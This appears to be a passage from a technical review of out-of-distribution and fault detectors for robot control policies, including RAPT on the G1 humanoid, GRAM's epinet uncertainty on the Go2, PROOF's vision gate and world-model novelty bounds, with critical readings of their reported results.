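Munn and colleagues trained policies for four tasks: walking at a commanded speed, two dances and throwing. They ran the policies in simulation without faults and recorded the robot's readings of its own joints and body. According to their data release, *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* (2026), each step has 96 numbers, or channels, for walking and 154 for dancing. They trained each task's detector on about 1.2 million steps, or between six and seven hours of movement.

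At every step, the detector works as follows:

1. A recurrent network (a GRU) combines the current readings with its memory of earlier ones.
2. A narrow layer compresses the result into a latent.
3. A decoder turns the latent into a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each channel, which together describe the reading it expects.

The compression and the noise added to the inputs during training discourage the network from copying the readings to its output. For walking, the researchers used a variant that predicts the current readings from the previous readings and action.

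The score for channel *i* at time *t* is the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading *o*:

ℓₜ,ᵢ = ½ [ (*o*ₜ,ᵢ − *μ*ₜ,ᵢ)² / *σ*²ₜ,ᵢ + log *σ*²ₜ,ᵢ ] + constant

Because the network predicts the variance at each step, it can allow more error at moments that are hard to predict. Suppose it predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 for an ankle's speed while the foot is in the air and 0.5 when the foot lands. An error of 0.5 then adds 12.5 to the score in the air but only 0.5 on landing. Unlike ACTI-Forward, RAPT can therefore handle such moments even if runs don't follow a similar schedule.

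### Thresholds for each channel and for the average

RAPT raises an alarm at time *t* if either of these conditions holds:

ℓₜ,ᵢ > *M*ᵢ + 5*s*ᵢ for at least one channel *i*

mean of ℓₜ,ᵢ over all channels > *M* + 3*s*

The first condition is the local gate, where *M*ᵢ is the highest score channel *i* reached in the calibration data and *s*ᵢ is the standard deviation. The second is the global gate, where *M* is an average of peak scores and *s* is a standard deviation. Engineers can also add a range detector, which raises an alarm when a raw reading falls outside the range seen in calibration.

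The local threshold is five standard deviations above the highest normal score, a level that had already made PEDM's alarms late. One reason for the wide margin is that a 20-second walk produces 1,000 steps of 96 scores each, and any one of those 96,000 scores can trigger the gate falsely. This simple rule lacks the statistical bound on false alarms that conformal prediction offers under its assumptions, and Munn and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle faults. They describe their gates as a practical compromise, since a humanoid needs thresholds for many channels and its false-alarm rate depends largely on rare normal events.

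### Results in simulation

For each task, the researchers ran 4,096 simulated robots. Half ran normally and half had one of 15 kinds of fault, including frozen sensors, late readings, altered motors and changed friction. The normal robots ran alongside the faulty ones, so a score that rose only because time had passed would have risen in both groups.

The researchers compared detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, or one normal episode in 200. Episodes in the released data last up to 20 seconds for walking and 30 seconds for dancing, so this rate is about one false alarm per 67 minutes of walking or 100 minutes of dancing. The table gives the percentage of faulty episodes that each detector caught at this rate, with the range detector switched on.

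| Detector | Walking | Dance 102 | Gangnam dance | Throwing | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 74 | 67 | 75 | 72 | 0.92 |
| LSTM-VAE | 36 | 44 | 42 | 30 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 34 | 42 | 38 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 31 | 41 | 37 | 29 | 0.67 |
| PatchAD | 16 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 0.73 |

RAPT averages 72%, which is 34 percentage points above the runner-up, LSTM-VAE, at 38%. LSTM-VAE is a recurrent network that also compresses and reconstructs readings. The paper's abstract gives the lead as 37%, which matches the difference between RAPT without the range detector (75%) and LSTM-VAE with it. The range detector slightly lowered RAPT's score because it added false alarms.

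The comparison leaves out PEDM, DEXTER and ACTI-Forward, so RAPT outperformed a weaker set of detectors than the one in the previous section. Munn and colleagues included only detectors fast enough for 50 decisions a second. They consider groups of networks computationally demanding at that speed, although PEDM's five networks were fast enough in Mittag and colleagues' tests. RAPT takes 1.63 milliseconds per step.

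Unlike in real use, the evaluation chose the threshold for a 0.5% false-positive rate after the fact, using the test's own normal episodes. The results therefore show how well RAPT's scores separate faulty episodes from normal ones, but they do not show that adding five standard deviations to the maximum produces that rate.

Measuring performance at such a low rate takes many normal episodes. With about 300, 0.5% is one and a half episodes, and the researchers found that one or two near-falls were setting the threshold. They enlarged the normal set for the Gangnam dance to 837 episodes. In the released results, AUROC was also a poor guide to performance at this rate. When the walking detector was trained on only a quarter of the data, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.89, but the share of faults it caught at the 0.5% rate fell from 70% to 57%.

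### Why one overall score misses faults

Munn and colleagues trained 48 models with different combinations of features to find out which parts of the design mattered. The method of combining channel scores had the largest effect. Models that used the highest single-channel score caught 54% of faults on average, while those that used the mean across channels caught 40%.

Averaging the score over all 96 channels can hide a fault in one joint or sensor. If one wrist reading is ten predicted standard deviations from its expected value, that channel's score rises by 50, but the mean rises by only about 0.5, which may be within ordinary variation.

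The global gate covers the opposite case. If every channel is two standard deviations off, each score rises by 2, which is probably too little to trigger any local gate. The mean score also rises by 2, but that can be enough to trigger the global gate because the mean normally varies much less than a single channel's score.

Predicting the variance as well as the mean added 10 percentage points in the same experiment, and giving the network a memory added 8.5. Reconstructing the current readings and predicting them from the previous step worked almost equally well on average.

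### Calibration on simulated or real movement

RAPT always learns its model of movement in simulation. The calibration data set only the thresholds, but they change what the detector can find.

Suppose friction in the real robot's shoulder makes the joint lag slightly, so that its score hovers around 30. In simulation, the same channel never scored above 12 and had a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts the threshold at 12 + 5 × 1.5 = 19.5. The alarm is therefore almost always on when the robot moves. An engineer can learn from this that there is a sim-to-real gap and which joint it affects, but it doesn't help an operator decide when to stop the robot, because the alarm doesn't turn on and off in response to events.

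Munn and colleagues therefore calibrated RAPT on three one-minute runs of the real G1 that they had verified as normal. If the lagging shoulder's score reaches 34 in those runs, with a standard deviation of 2, its threshold becomes 44. The lag no longer triggers an alarm, but a collision that pushes the score to 60 does. Because the new thresholds account for any constant difference between the simulator and the hardware, such as sensor noise or motor delay, the alarm responds only to changes since calibration.

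This makes the alarm usable, but it no longer indicates whether the robot is inside the policy's training distribution. A robot can walk outside that distribution all day without triggering the alarm, provided it did the same during the three minutes of calibration. That is often what an operator wants, but someone has to check the calibration runs by other means, because the detector will treat any fault in them as normal.

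Calibrating on hardware also makes the monitor less sensitive. A new fault that raises the shoulder's score from 30 to 40 would exceed the simulation threshold but not the hardware one. Three minutes of hardware data is also only 9,000 steps, so ordinary events missing from it, such as a small stumble or a change in the motors as they warm up, can cause false alarms later. Normal movement is much easier to collect in simulation, but it doesn't reflect how the real robot differs from the simulated one.

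The wrists of the G1 show what simulation thresholds are good for. A joint controller typically computes its torque as

torque = *K*ₚ · (target angle − actual angle) − *K*_d · (joint speed)

where *K*ₚ and *K*_d are settings called gains. If holding a wrist steady takes 1 N·m, a *K*ₚ of 20 leaves an error of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and a *K*ₚ of 5 leaves about 11 degrees. While Munn and colleagues were setting up the real robot, RAPT's alarms exposed wrist gains that were too weak. Range checks had missed the problem, presumably because a slack wrist still stays within its usual angles. Had the team calibrated on hardware with the wrong gains already in place, the thresholds would probably have absorbed this error too.

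### Seventy-eight runs on the real robot

The hardware test consisted of 63 abnormal runs and 15 normal ones. In the abnormal runs, the researchers pushed the robot, added loads, delayed its commands, disabled motors, scrambled the order of its readings and introduced other faults. The normal runs lasted one, two, four or ten minutes, and the researchers recorded half of the longer ones the day after calibration to check whether the thresholds still worked.

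RAPT detected 56 of the 63 abnormal runs, or 89%. It raised a false alarm in one of the 15 normal runs, which was a ten-minute run.

Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate as low as 0.5%. One false alarm in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 32%. The true rate could therefore match the one used in simulation or be as high as about one run in three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 normal runs in a row without an alarm.

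The units differ as well. A ten-minute run is as long as thirty 20-second episodes. If each episode had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a ten-minute run would have a 14% chance of at least one. A rate per hour would be easier to compare across tests and more useful to an operator.

The 89% depends on which faults the researchers chose and how severe they made them. Some faults destabilised the robot at once, so several of the released recordings end within 22 steps, which is less than half a second. The recordings do not mark when each fault began, so readers cannot work out from them how much warning the alarm gave.

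An earlier version of the paper reported separate results for the parts of the system on 24 abnormal runs. The range detector, which applies simple limits to the raw readings, caught 15 runs, nearly as many as the recurrent model's 16. Together they caught 18. The model helped in cases such as contact with a wall, where the readings stayed within their limits. All the hardware results come from short sessions with one type of robot, so they do not show how well the thresholds would work after months of wear.

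### Detection before a policy runs

RAPT can measure the sim-to-real gap only while the robot is moving. In 2021, researchers had already used OOD detection to choose between policies before running any of them on a real robot. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, trained 60 policies in simulation to pick up a cube using camera images, with different kinds of domain randomization. Testing one policy on the real arm took over an hour, so they looked for a way to rank all 60 from the same small set of recorded real observations:

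1. Run each policy in the simulation it trained in, and record the activations of one layer of its network.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to those activations.
3. Feed the real observations to the policy and calculate how likely the resulting activations are under the fitted mixture. The average log-likelihood is the policy's familiarity score, *r*.
4. Test the policy in simulated scenes it has not trained on. Its performance is the validation score, *s*.
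5. Rescale both scores so that the worst of the 60 policies gets 0 and the best gets 1, and multiply them.

Multiplying the two rescaled scores favours policies that do well on both. A policy with 0.9 in simulation and 0.2 for familiarity gets 0.18, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Both scores are needed because a policy can score well for familiarity with real images and still be bad at grasping.

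Leibovich and colleagues then tested every policy on the real arm, where success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. They compared 225 rankings, produced with different settings, against the real results. The combined score ranked the policies more accurately than simulation performance alone in 87% of cases and more accurately than familiarity alone in 86%. As few as 64 real observations gave similar results.

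The real data helped more when the simulated test was less randomized. Adding the familiarity score improved the correlation with real performance by 53% on average when the test had no randomization, but by only 5% when randomization was heavy, so the heavily randomized test had already captured most of what the real images could add. All 225 rankings cover the same 60 policies on one task. The policies' training worlds varied only in appearance, so the study does not show whether the method can rank policies by how well they cope with unfamiliar mass or friction.

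Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, went further and predicted success rates. Their two grasping policies had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations on a real arm, so the gap was between normal and changed surroundings. They used an image generator to edit photographs of the normal scene, adding, for example, a person beside the table or red lighting. A detector then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from its representations of normal images.

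The policies succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so the researchers set the threshold to flag 35% of normal images. They then predicted the success rate in a new condition from the share of edited images that the detector did not flag. Across twelve conditions and more than 500 real trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The detector correctly predicted that a change in table height would lower the success rate far more than a person standing nearby would.

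This method cannot predict the effect of anything a photograph does not show, such as extra weight in an object that looks the same. RAPT's body readings can reflect that weight, but only once the robot is carrying the object.

### What happens after an alarm

The operator, not RAPT, decides before each task how the robot should respond to an alarm. In the tests, the robot stopped and stood still, stepped back from a collision, or increased its joints' resistance to motion so that it fell in a controlled way. None of these responses is certain to prevent damage. Standing still may be appropriate when a sensor freezes but not when the robot is shoved, and the alarm may come only after a fall has become unavoidable.

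The channel scores can also help an engineer diagnose the cause of an alarm afterwards. RAPT traces the alarm back through the network's memory to find which readings contributed most and when. It gives these findings, along with the joint movements and sometimes a camera image, to a language model, which picks a likely cause from 21 categories. The language model picked correctly in 75% of a set of difficult cases. The diagnosis comes too late to influence the robot's response.

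*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for switching the G1 to a policy trained to keep its balance. The monitor estimates whether that policy could still bring the robot to a stable stand within three seconds. It could therefore respond to a hard push on a robot with no faults, but it would probably not respond to a slack wrist, even if the readings were very unusual.

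To train the monitor, Feng and colleagues defined a function *g*(*x*) that is zero or less when the robot is upright and still, and positive otherwise. The monitor learns

*V*(*x*) = E[ lowest value of *g* over the next 3 seconds under the balancing policy ]

A high *V* means recovery is unlikely. A second network learns to reproduce these estimates on the training data, and a large disagreement between the two networks marks a state as unfamiliar. The robot switches to the balancing policy if *V* exceeds −0.2 or the disagreement exceeds 0.2.

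In simulation, the monitor never interrupted a healthy walking policy when nothing disturbed it. With pushes lasting up to 0.3 seconds, it intervened in 20% of trials and reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9%. For a walking policy with very noisy sensors and no pushes, it intervened in 93% of trials and reduced falls from 35% to 11%. The monitor predicted every fall of the healthy policy, so the remaining falls were largely cases in which the balancing policy could not recover. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on the physical robot but did not report success rates, and they describe the learned estimates as uncalibrated.

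## A walking robot that adapts and measures its own uncertainty

RAPT is separate from the policy it monitors, whereas GRAM combines adaptation and a check for unfamiliar conditions in one policy. GRAM estimates hidden conditions as RMA does, measures how uncertain the estimate is, and shifts towards a more robust way of walking as the uncertainty rises. Queeney and colleagues first tested it in simulation in 2024. Their revised paper, published in a journal in 2026, adds trials on a real Go2, the four-legged robot that Li and colleagues used in their load trials.

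GRAM's latent has eight numbers, like RMA's, and its adaptation module estimates them from the last 16 steps, or about a third of a second.

### Several estimates from one history

The adaptation module is an epistemic neural network. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training data can reduce it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that a network rates as 50% likely to be a rabbit and 50% likely to be a duck. People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have trained on too few drawings like it. An ordinary network gives the same output in both cases.

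An epistemic network has an extra input *ξ*, which in GRAM is a list of eight random numbers:

*φ*(*h*, *ξ*) = *φ*_base(*h*) + *φ*_epi(*h*, *ξ*)

Here *h* is the recent history, *φ*_base is an ordinary adaptation module, and *φ*_epi is a much smaller network called the epinet. GRAM draws eight different lists *ξ* for the same history to get eight estimates of the latent. It uses their average *μ* as the best estimate and their variance, summed over the latent's eight numbers, as the uncertainty *u*.

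The epinet consists of two small networks with the same structure. One of them, *P*, keeps its random starting weights permanently. The other, *L*, learns:

*φ*_epi(*h*, *ξ*) = [*L*(*h*, *ξ*) − *P*(*h*, *ξ*)]ᵀ *ξ*

Training reduces the same squared error as in RMA, averaged over many random lists. For any one history, this average splits into two parts:

E ‖*z* − *φ*(*h*, *ξ*)‖² = ‖*z* − *μ*‖² + *u*

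where *z* is the true latent, and *μ* and *u* are the mean and variance over all possible lists. Training therefore makes the average estimate more accurate and also shrinks the spread. To shrink the spread, *L* has to learn to cancel *P*. It gets practice at this only on histories from training, so on very different histories the two networks will probably not cancel.

Suppose for simplicity that *ξ* and the latent are single numbers and that *L* and *P* depend only on the history. On a familiar history, *P* outputs 0.80 and *L* outputs 0.79, so the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01. On an unfamiliar one, *P* outputs 0.50 and *L* outputs 0.10, so the standard deviation rises to 0.40.

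The spread can be small even when the module has not identified the conditions. When two familiar conditions produce the same movement, training pulls every estimate towards the same average of their latents, so the estimates agree although the cause is ambiguous. The spread is meant to show whether the history resembles those in training, not whether only one condition could have produced it.

### Why the spread may fail to grow

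The idea of adding a fixed random network comes from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained groups of networks, each paired with its own random network. With enough capacity and training, the pairs' predictions agree with one another where there is training data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on how the trained and random networks generalise, so they usually differ but are not guaranteed to.

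The mathematical support is limited to simple models. Osband and colleagues proved that an epinet can reproduce exact Bayesian uncertainty when the model is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the list *ξ* is very long. They call this result a "sanity check". GRAM uses nonlinear networks and a list of eight numbers, so experiments are needed to show whether its spread grows in the right places.

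Results with images give some reason for caution. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, added an epinet to an image classifier and tested it on pictures of things outside its training categories. The epinet helped slightly, but the classifier was not much better than chance at separating these pictures from familiar ones. The researchers call epinets "far from the complete solution". The result does not apply directly to GRAM, because their test scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in its averaged prediction, while GRAM uses the spread between predictions.

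### Moving the latent towards a robust value

GRAM reserves one latent, *z*_rob, for conditions it cannot identify. The latent that reaches the policy is a mixture of this value and the average estimate:

*ẑ* = (1 − *α*) *z*_rob + *α μ*

*α* = exp(−*β* · max(*u* − *δ*, 0))

The robust latent is a list of eight zeros, so the formula shrinks the estimate towards zero. The policy receives the full estimate when *α* is 1 and almost none of it when *α* is near 0.

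After training, Queeney and colleagues set *δ* and *β* from uncertainties recorded in familiar simulated conditions. They set *δ* to the 90% quantile, *q*₉₀, which is the level that 90% of those uncertainties do not exceed. At that level the exponent is zero and *α* = 1. They then chose *β* so that *α* = 0.01 at the 99% quantile, *q*₉₉, which gives

*β* = ln(100) / (*q*₉₉ − *q*₉₀) ≈ 4.61 / (*q*₉₉ − *q*₉₀)

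If *q*₉₀ is 0.10 and *q*₉₉ is 0.20, *β* is about 46, and the weight falls as follows:

| Uncertainty *u* | Weight *α* on the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 1.00 |
| 0.115 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 |

The weight has already halved 15% of the way from the 90% to the 99% quantile, so the change is graded but steep.

With these settings, *α* drops below 1 on 10% of steps even in familiar conditions. That rate would be far too high for an alarm, but it does little harm in GRAM because the robot only uses a latent somewhat closer to the robust one for that step and keeps walking.

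### Learning to walk while an opponent pushes

The robust latent is useful only if the policy walks well when it receives it. Queeney and colleagues therefore trained one policy in two ways at once, using many simulated robots in parallel:

- In adaptive training, the policy receives the true latent, as in RMA's first phase.
- In robust training, the policy receives the eight zeros, and a second policy, the adversary, tries to make it fail.

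The adversary pushes the robot's body horizontally 5% of the time. It chooses the direction and is trained to lower the walking policy's score. The maximum push grows during training from nothing to a 1 m/s change in the robot's speed. Because the zeros contain no information about load or friction, the walking policy has to learn one gait that withstands the pushes in all the training conditions.

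Each simulated robot alternates between the two kinds of training. In the first version of the paper, it switched every 24 steps, or about half a second, so a single walk contained stretches of both. A later phase leaves out the adversary because it trains the adaptation module to make the eight estimates agree in familiar conditions.

The adversary only pushes the robot; it doesn't add weight, tilt the ground or lock a joint. The method therefore assumes that a gait that survives hard pushes will also cope with other unexpected conditions. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM may fail in extreme conditions that this training does not represent well.

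### Returns in simulation

Queeney and colleagues trained all the policies on flat, solid ground with added loads from −1 to 3 kg and variations in friction, motor strength and joint-angle readings. They then scored each policy from 0 to 1 on how well it followed a commanded velocity in three groups of conditions. The slightly unfamiliar group consisted of a 6 kg load, a 5° slope, ground with 5 cm of roughness and a frozen back hip joint. The very unfamiliar group consisted of a 9 kg load, a 10° slope, ground with 10 cm of roughness and a frozen joint chosen at random.

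| Method | Familiar | Slightly unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust training alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptation alone | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Adaptation alone was best in familiar conditions and worst in very unfamiliar ones. Compared with adaptation, robust training scored 0.07 lower in familiar conditions and 0.17 higher in the hardest group. GRAM scored within 0.02 of the best method in both and was ahead in the conditions between them. All four methods did far worse in the hardest group than in familiar conditions, so the fallback only partly prevents the loss in performance.

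In unfamiliar runs, the average *α* was moderate, while the average over the lowest quarter of steps was low. GRAM therefore used much of its adaptive estimate most of the time and shifted close to the robust latent only at particular moments.

### Trials on the real robot

Queeney and colleagues ran 105 trials on the real Go2, five for each combination of three methods and seven scenarios. The robot had to walk 6 m at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. In the four easier scenarios (normal conditions, a frozen back hip, and a 5° slope up or down), the robot reached the goal in every trial. It took 8.2 seconds on average with GRAM, 8.7 with robust training and 9.4 with adaptation alone.

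Adaptation alone had the highest score in familiar simulated conditions, but it was the slowest even on a normal floor with no load, taking 8.6 seconds compared with 8.0 for GRAM. The researchers attribute the slower time to the sim-to-real gap. Even an ordinary floor can therefore differ enough from the simulator to affect a policy trained on a narrow range of conditions.

The three difficult scenarios separated the methods much more clearly:

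| Scenario | GRAM | Robust training alone | Adaptation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery whiteboard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Many of the adaptive policy's failures came when conditions changed during the walk, such as at the first step onto the foam. The robust policy failed when its wide stance got it stuck, but it failed only three more trials than GRAM. If the two methods were equally reliable and three of their 30 combined trials failed, all three failures would be the robust policy's about one time in nine. GRAM's advantage over the adaptive policy is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

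The result for adaptation alone also reflects the deliberately narrow training. The A1 robot with RMA carried twice its heaviest training load, but it had also trained on uneven ground. In this experiment, the 9 kg load was three times the heaviest in training, and the policy had trained only on flat, solid ground.

### The same load after wider training

To test how much the training range matters, Queeney and colleagues retrained all the methods in simulation with loads of up to 9 kg instead of 3 kg, then compared the policies under a 9 kg load. Robust training had done better than adaptation alone and domain randomization with the original range, but with the wider range adaptation alone did best and robust training was too conservative. The load and the robot were the same in both tests, so whether a 9 kg load is unfamiliar depends on the training set.

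After the original training, GRAM's *α* fell as the load grew. After the wider training, *α* stayed high across the whole range of loads, and GRAM performed about as well as adaptation alone. Nobody had to label which loads GRAM had trained on, because *δ* and *β* come from the uncertainties recorded in its training conditions.

Training on one kind of change can also help a policy handle another. In the first version, the researchers kept training loads at 3 kg or less but added robots with a frozen joint. Under a 6 kg load with all joints working, this raised the score of adaptation alone from 0.50 to 0.86. At 10 kg, that score rose only from 0.07 to 0.21, while GRAM scored 0.80 without the frozen joints in training and 0.82 with them. The parameter ranges used in training are therefore an incomplete guide to where a policy will fail.

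An engineer who expects 9 kg loads would do better to include them in training than to rely on GRAM's robust latent, which is meant as a fallback for changes that nobody anticipated.

### How much the uncertainty measure contributes

The results so far could come from the uncertainty measure or simply from having trained with an adversary. Queeney and colleagues tested this in simulation by removing or changing parts of the system:

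| Version | Familiar | Slightly unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Joint training, no uncertainty module | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| No alternation between kinds of training | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Without the uncertainty module, the policy never moves its estimate of the latent towards the robust value. It still scored 0.55 in very unfamiliar conditions, compared with 0.42 for adaptation alone. Joint training therefore accounts for 0.13 of GRAM's gain of 0.16, and the uncertainty module for 0.03. In the other two groups, the module lowered the score by 0.01, which is within the reported variation.

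Joint training probably helps because both ways of walking share one network, so what the policy learns from being pushed carries over to its adaptive mode. Without alternation between the two modes, the score in the hardest group fell to 0.46. When a robot switches to adaptive training just after a push, the policy has to recover while using the adaptive latent, which it doesn't get to practice in ordinary adaptive training.

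The version with two separate policies is the most like a conventional detector with a fallback, because it switches from the adaptive policy to the robust one when the uncertainty crosses a threshold. In the hardest group, the robust policy scored 0.59 on its own, but the combination scored 0.41, no better than adaptation alone. Good switching should have brought a large gain. The uncertainty may have crossed the threshold too late or too rarely, or switching between two separately trained gaits may have unbalanced the robot. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, and they include no AUROC or detection delay for the uncertainty measure.

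In the first version, several other pairs of quantiles for setting *δ* and *β* gave nearly the same performance. This makes GRAM easy to set up, but it would also be expected if the blending had little effect. The hardware trials did not include the version without the module, so they cannot show how much the module contributed to the 15 of 15 result.

### A hard switch for a robot with a camera

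Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, also measured how much fallback training and an uncertainty signal each contribute, using a later system for the Go2. They gave the robot a depth camera and trained it to walk without vision when the images become unreliable. During training they corrupted some of the images, and for those images the teacher policy showed the student how to walk using only its body sensors. The student also learned to predict the variance of its own visual estimate. A gate uses this variance and other inputs to control whether the visual latent reaches the policy.

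The gate is either open or closed, whereas GRAM blends its latents. Wang and colleagues rejected a graded gate because their policy had trained only with a full visual latent or with zeros, so a half-strength latent would be new to it. GRAM faces a similar risk because it blends latents only after training, though the risk may be smaller because its latents already vary continuously with load and friction. To stop the gate from flickering, Wang and colleagues used two thresholds. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8.

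They tested three versions in simulation with heavily corrupted images on five kinds of terrain. A student whose teacher had never practised without vision failed every run. A version with fallback training but no variance estimate or gate averaged an 85% success rate, and the complete system averaged 99%. As with GRAM, most of the benefit came from teaching the policy a usable fallback, but here the uncertainty signal and gate also prevented most of the remaining failures.

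The gate had an easier task than GRAM's epinet because it trained on images labelled as clean or corrupted, and the main test used stronger forms of the same corruptions. It also rejected two patterns absent from training, stripes and reflection-like ellipses. On the real robot, the system kept walking in nearly all tests with blocked, overexposed or noisy images. But under strong artificial motion blur on stairs, it succeeded in only three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

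The predicted variance alone would have been a poor alarm. It rose sharply whenever the robot jumped over a gap, even with a clean image, because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view. The robot had trained on such jumps, and the gate stayed open during them when the image was clean.

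## Alarms taken from models the agent already has

GRAM and PROOF measure uncertainty with parts that engineers added to the policy for that purpose. Some agents already contain a network whose outputs could serve as an alarm. Examples are a world model, which predicts the agent's future observations, and a large robot policy, which computes thousands of internal activations from camera images and instructions. Researchers have built alarms from both, but many of the alarms for robot policies predict whether the task will fail rather than detect whether the environment has changed.

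### How much an image changes the latent

Detectors such as PEDM and ACTI-Forward need a dynamics model trained separately for monitoring. The DreamerV2 agent already has one because it learns its policy inside a world model. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton et al., 2025) uses this world model to detect sudden, lasting changes, which it calls novelties.

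DreamerV2 keeps a summary *h* of the episode so far. When a new image *x* arrives, the network combines it with *h* and outputs probabilities for the possible values of a latent *z*. It also predicts those probabilities from *h* alone, and training pulls the two sets together. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference that remains:

KL[*P* ‖ *Q*] = E[ log *P*(*z*) − log *Q*(*z*) ], with *z* drawn from *P*

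It is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same, and large when *P* assigns high probability to values that are unlikely under *Q*. The divergence between the probabilities with and without the new image therefore measures how surprising the image is.

An alarm also needs a level at which surprise becomes too high. Zollicoffer and colleagues get this level from the same network by running it again with a blank history, *h*₀. The detector raises an alarm whenever the following inequality fails:

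KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] ≤ KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)]

All three divergences are averages over the same distribution, *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*). Writing them out makes the term log *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) cancel on the right, which leaves

E[ log *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) − log *p*(*z* | *h*) ] ≤ E[ log *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*) − log *p*(*z* | *h*₀) ]

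The left side measures how much the image changes the latent when the model is also given the history, and the right side measures that change when the model is given only the image. In a familiar environment, the model can predict most of the image's content from the history, so the left side is small.

Suppose the latent has four possible values, and the history and image together make it certain that the value is A. The history alone gives A a probability of 0.90, the image alone gives it 0.80, and without either its probability is 0.25. The left side is −ln 0.90 = 0.11 and the right side is ln(0.80 / 0.25) = 1.16, so the detector raises no alarm. Now suppose a door fails to open, and the image indicates value B, which had a probability of only 0.02 given the history alone. The left side rises to 3.91. If the image alone gives B a probability of 0.60, the right side is 0.88, and the detector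 raises an alarm.

### In what sense there is no threshold

The network recomputes the right side at every step, so nobody has to choose a percentile or a number of standard deviations. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider this essential because tuning a threshold requires some idea of the changes to come. That objection applies to thresholds tuned on examples of faults, but it is weaker against thresholds calibrated on normal data, which require only a decision about how many false alarms to accept.

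The bound has no setting that an operator could change to get fewer false alarms, and its false-positive rate depends on how well the world model has learned. Early in training, the inequality fails for nearly every image, so nearly all of them count as novel.

The mathematical support is also limited. If training had reduced the left side exactly to zero, the inequality would hold whenever the image alone predicts the latent at least as well as no information does, but real training leaves some error. The researchers note that the inequality can fail without any novelty because KL divergence is not a true distance, and they call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee.

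### Results in games and simulated bodies

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound in a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies that the agent observed through images. They compared the bound with Danesh and Fern's detector, RIQN, and with a simpler method that compares the image the world model predicts before using the real image with the one it predicts afterward. They tuned the thresholds of both alternatives for each environment.

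The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every environment. RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated bodies, and reached 52% in the grid world. Detection varied much more:

| Change | AUROC, world model | Delay, bound (steps) | AUROC, RIQN | Delay, RIQN (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| Walker: much higher friction | at least 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.72 | 13.6 |
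| Boxing: one arm stops working | 0.71 | 52.6 | 0.51 | 347.5 |
| Cartpole: heavier pole | 0.80 | 51.9 | 0.92 | 6.2 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 0.51 | 112.9 | 0.49 | 103.0 |

The world model's AUROC uses only the left side of the inequality, so it evaluates the surprise signal, not the bound. RIQN's short delay on Cartpole is weaker evidence of fast detection than it seems. Its false-positive rate there was 68%, so the alarm would often be on soon after a change even if it didn't detect it.

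Some of the bound's short delays also need caution. In normal runs, the surprise score is highest in the first few steps, when the model has little history. The changes to friction and body shape began at step 1, so the detector may have been responding partly to the start of the episode. A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't rule this out, since it allows ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode, and all ten could come at the start. Comparing each run with a fault-free twin, as Mittag and colleagues do, would show how much of the response came from the change itself.

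Results were mixed for other world model designs. With a transformer-based model, the AUROC on Freeway fell to between 0.68 and 0.88. The bound does not apply to a third design, which predicts images directly and has no suitable latent.

Another experiment exposed a problem with learning the world model alongside the policy. In the grid world, the agent always walked from left to right through a door, so it hardly ever saw the door's other side. The researchers then disabled the goal and checked whether the detector flagged the steps that involved it. The detector often flagged the view back through the door instead, even though that view was normal for that world, and its accuracy was 49%. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

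### Success in strange scenes and failure in ordinary ones

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. Operators mostly want to know whether the robot is about to fail, so most monitors for VLAs try to predict failure.

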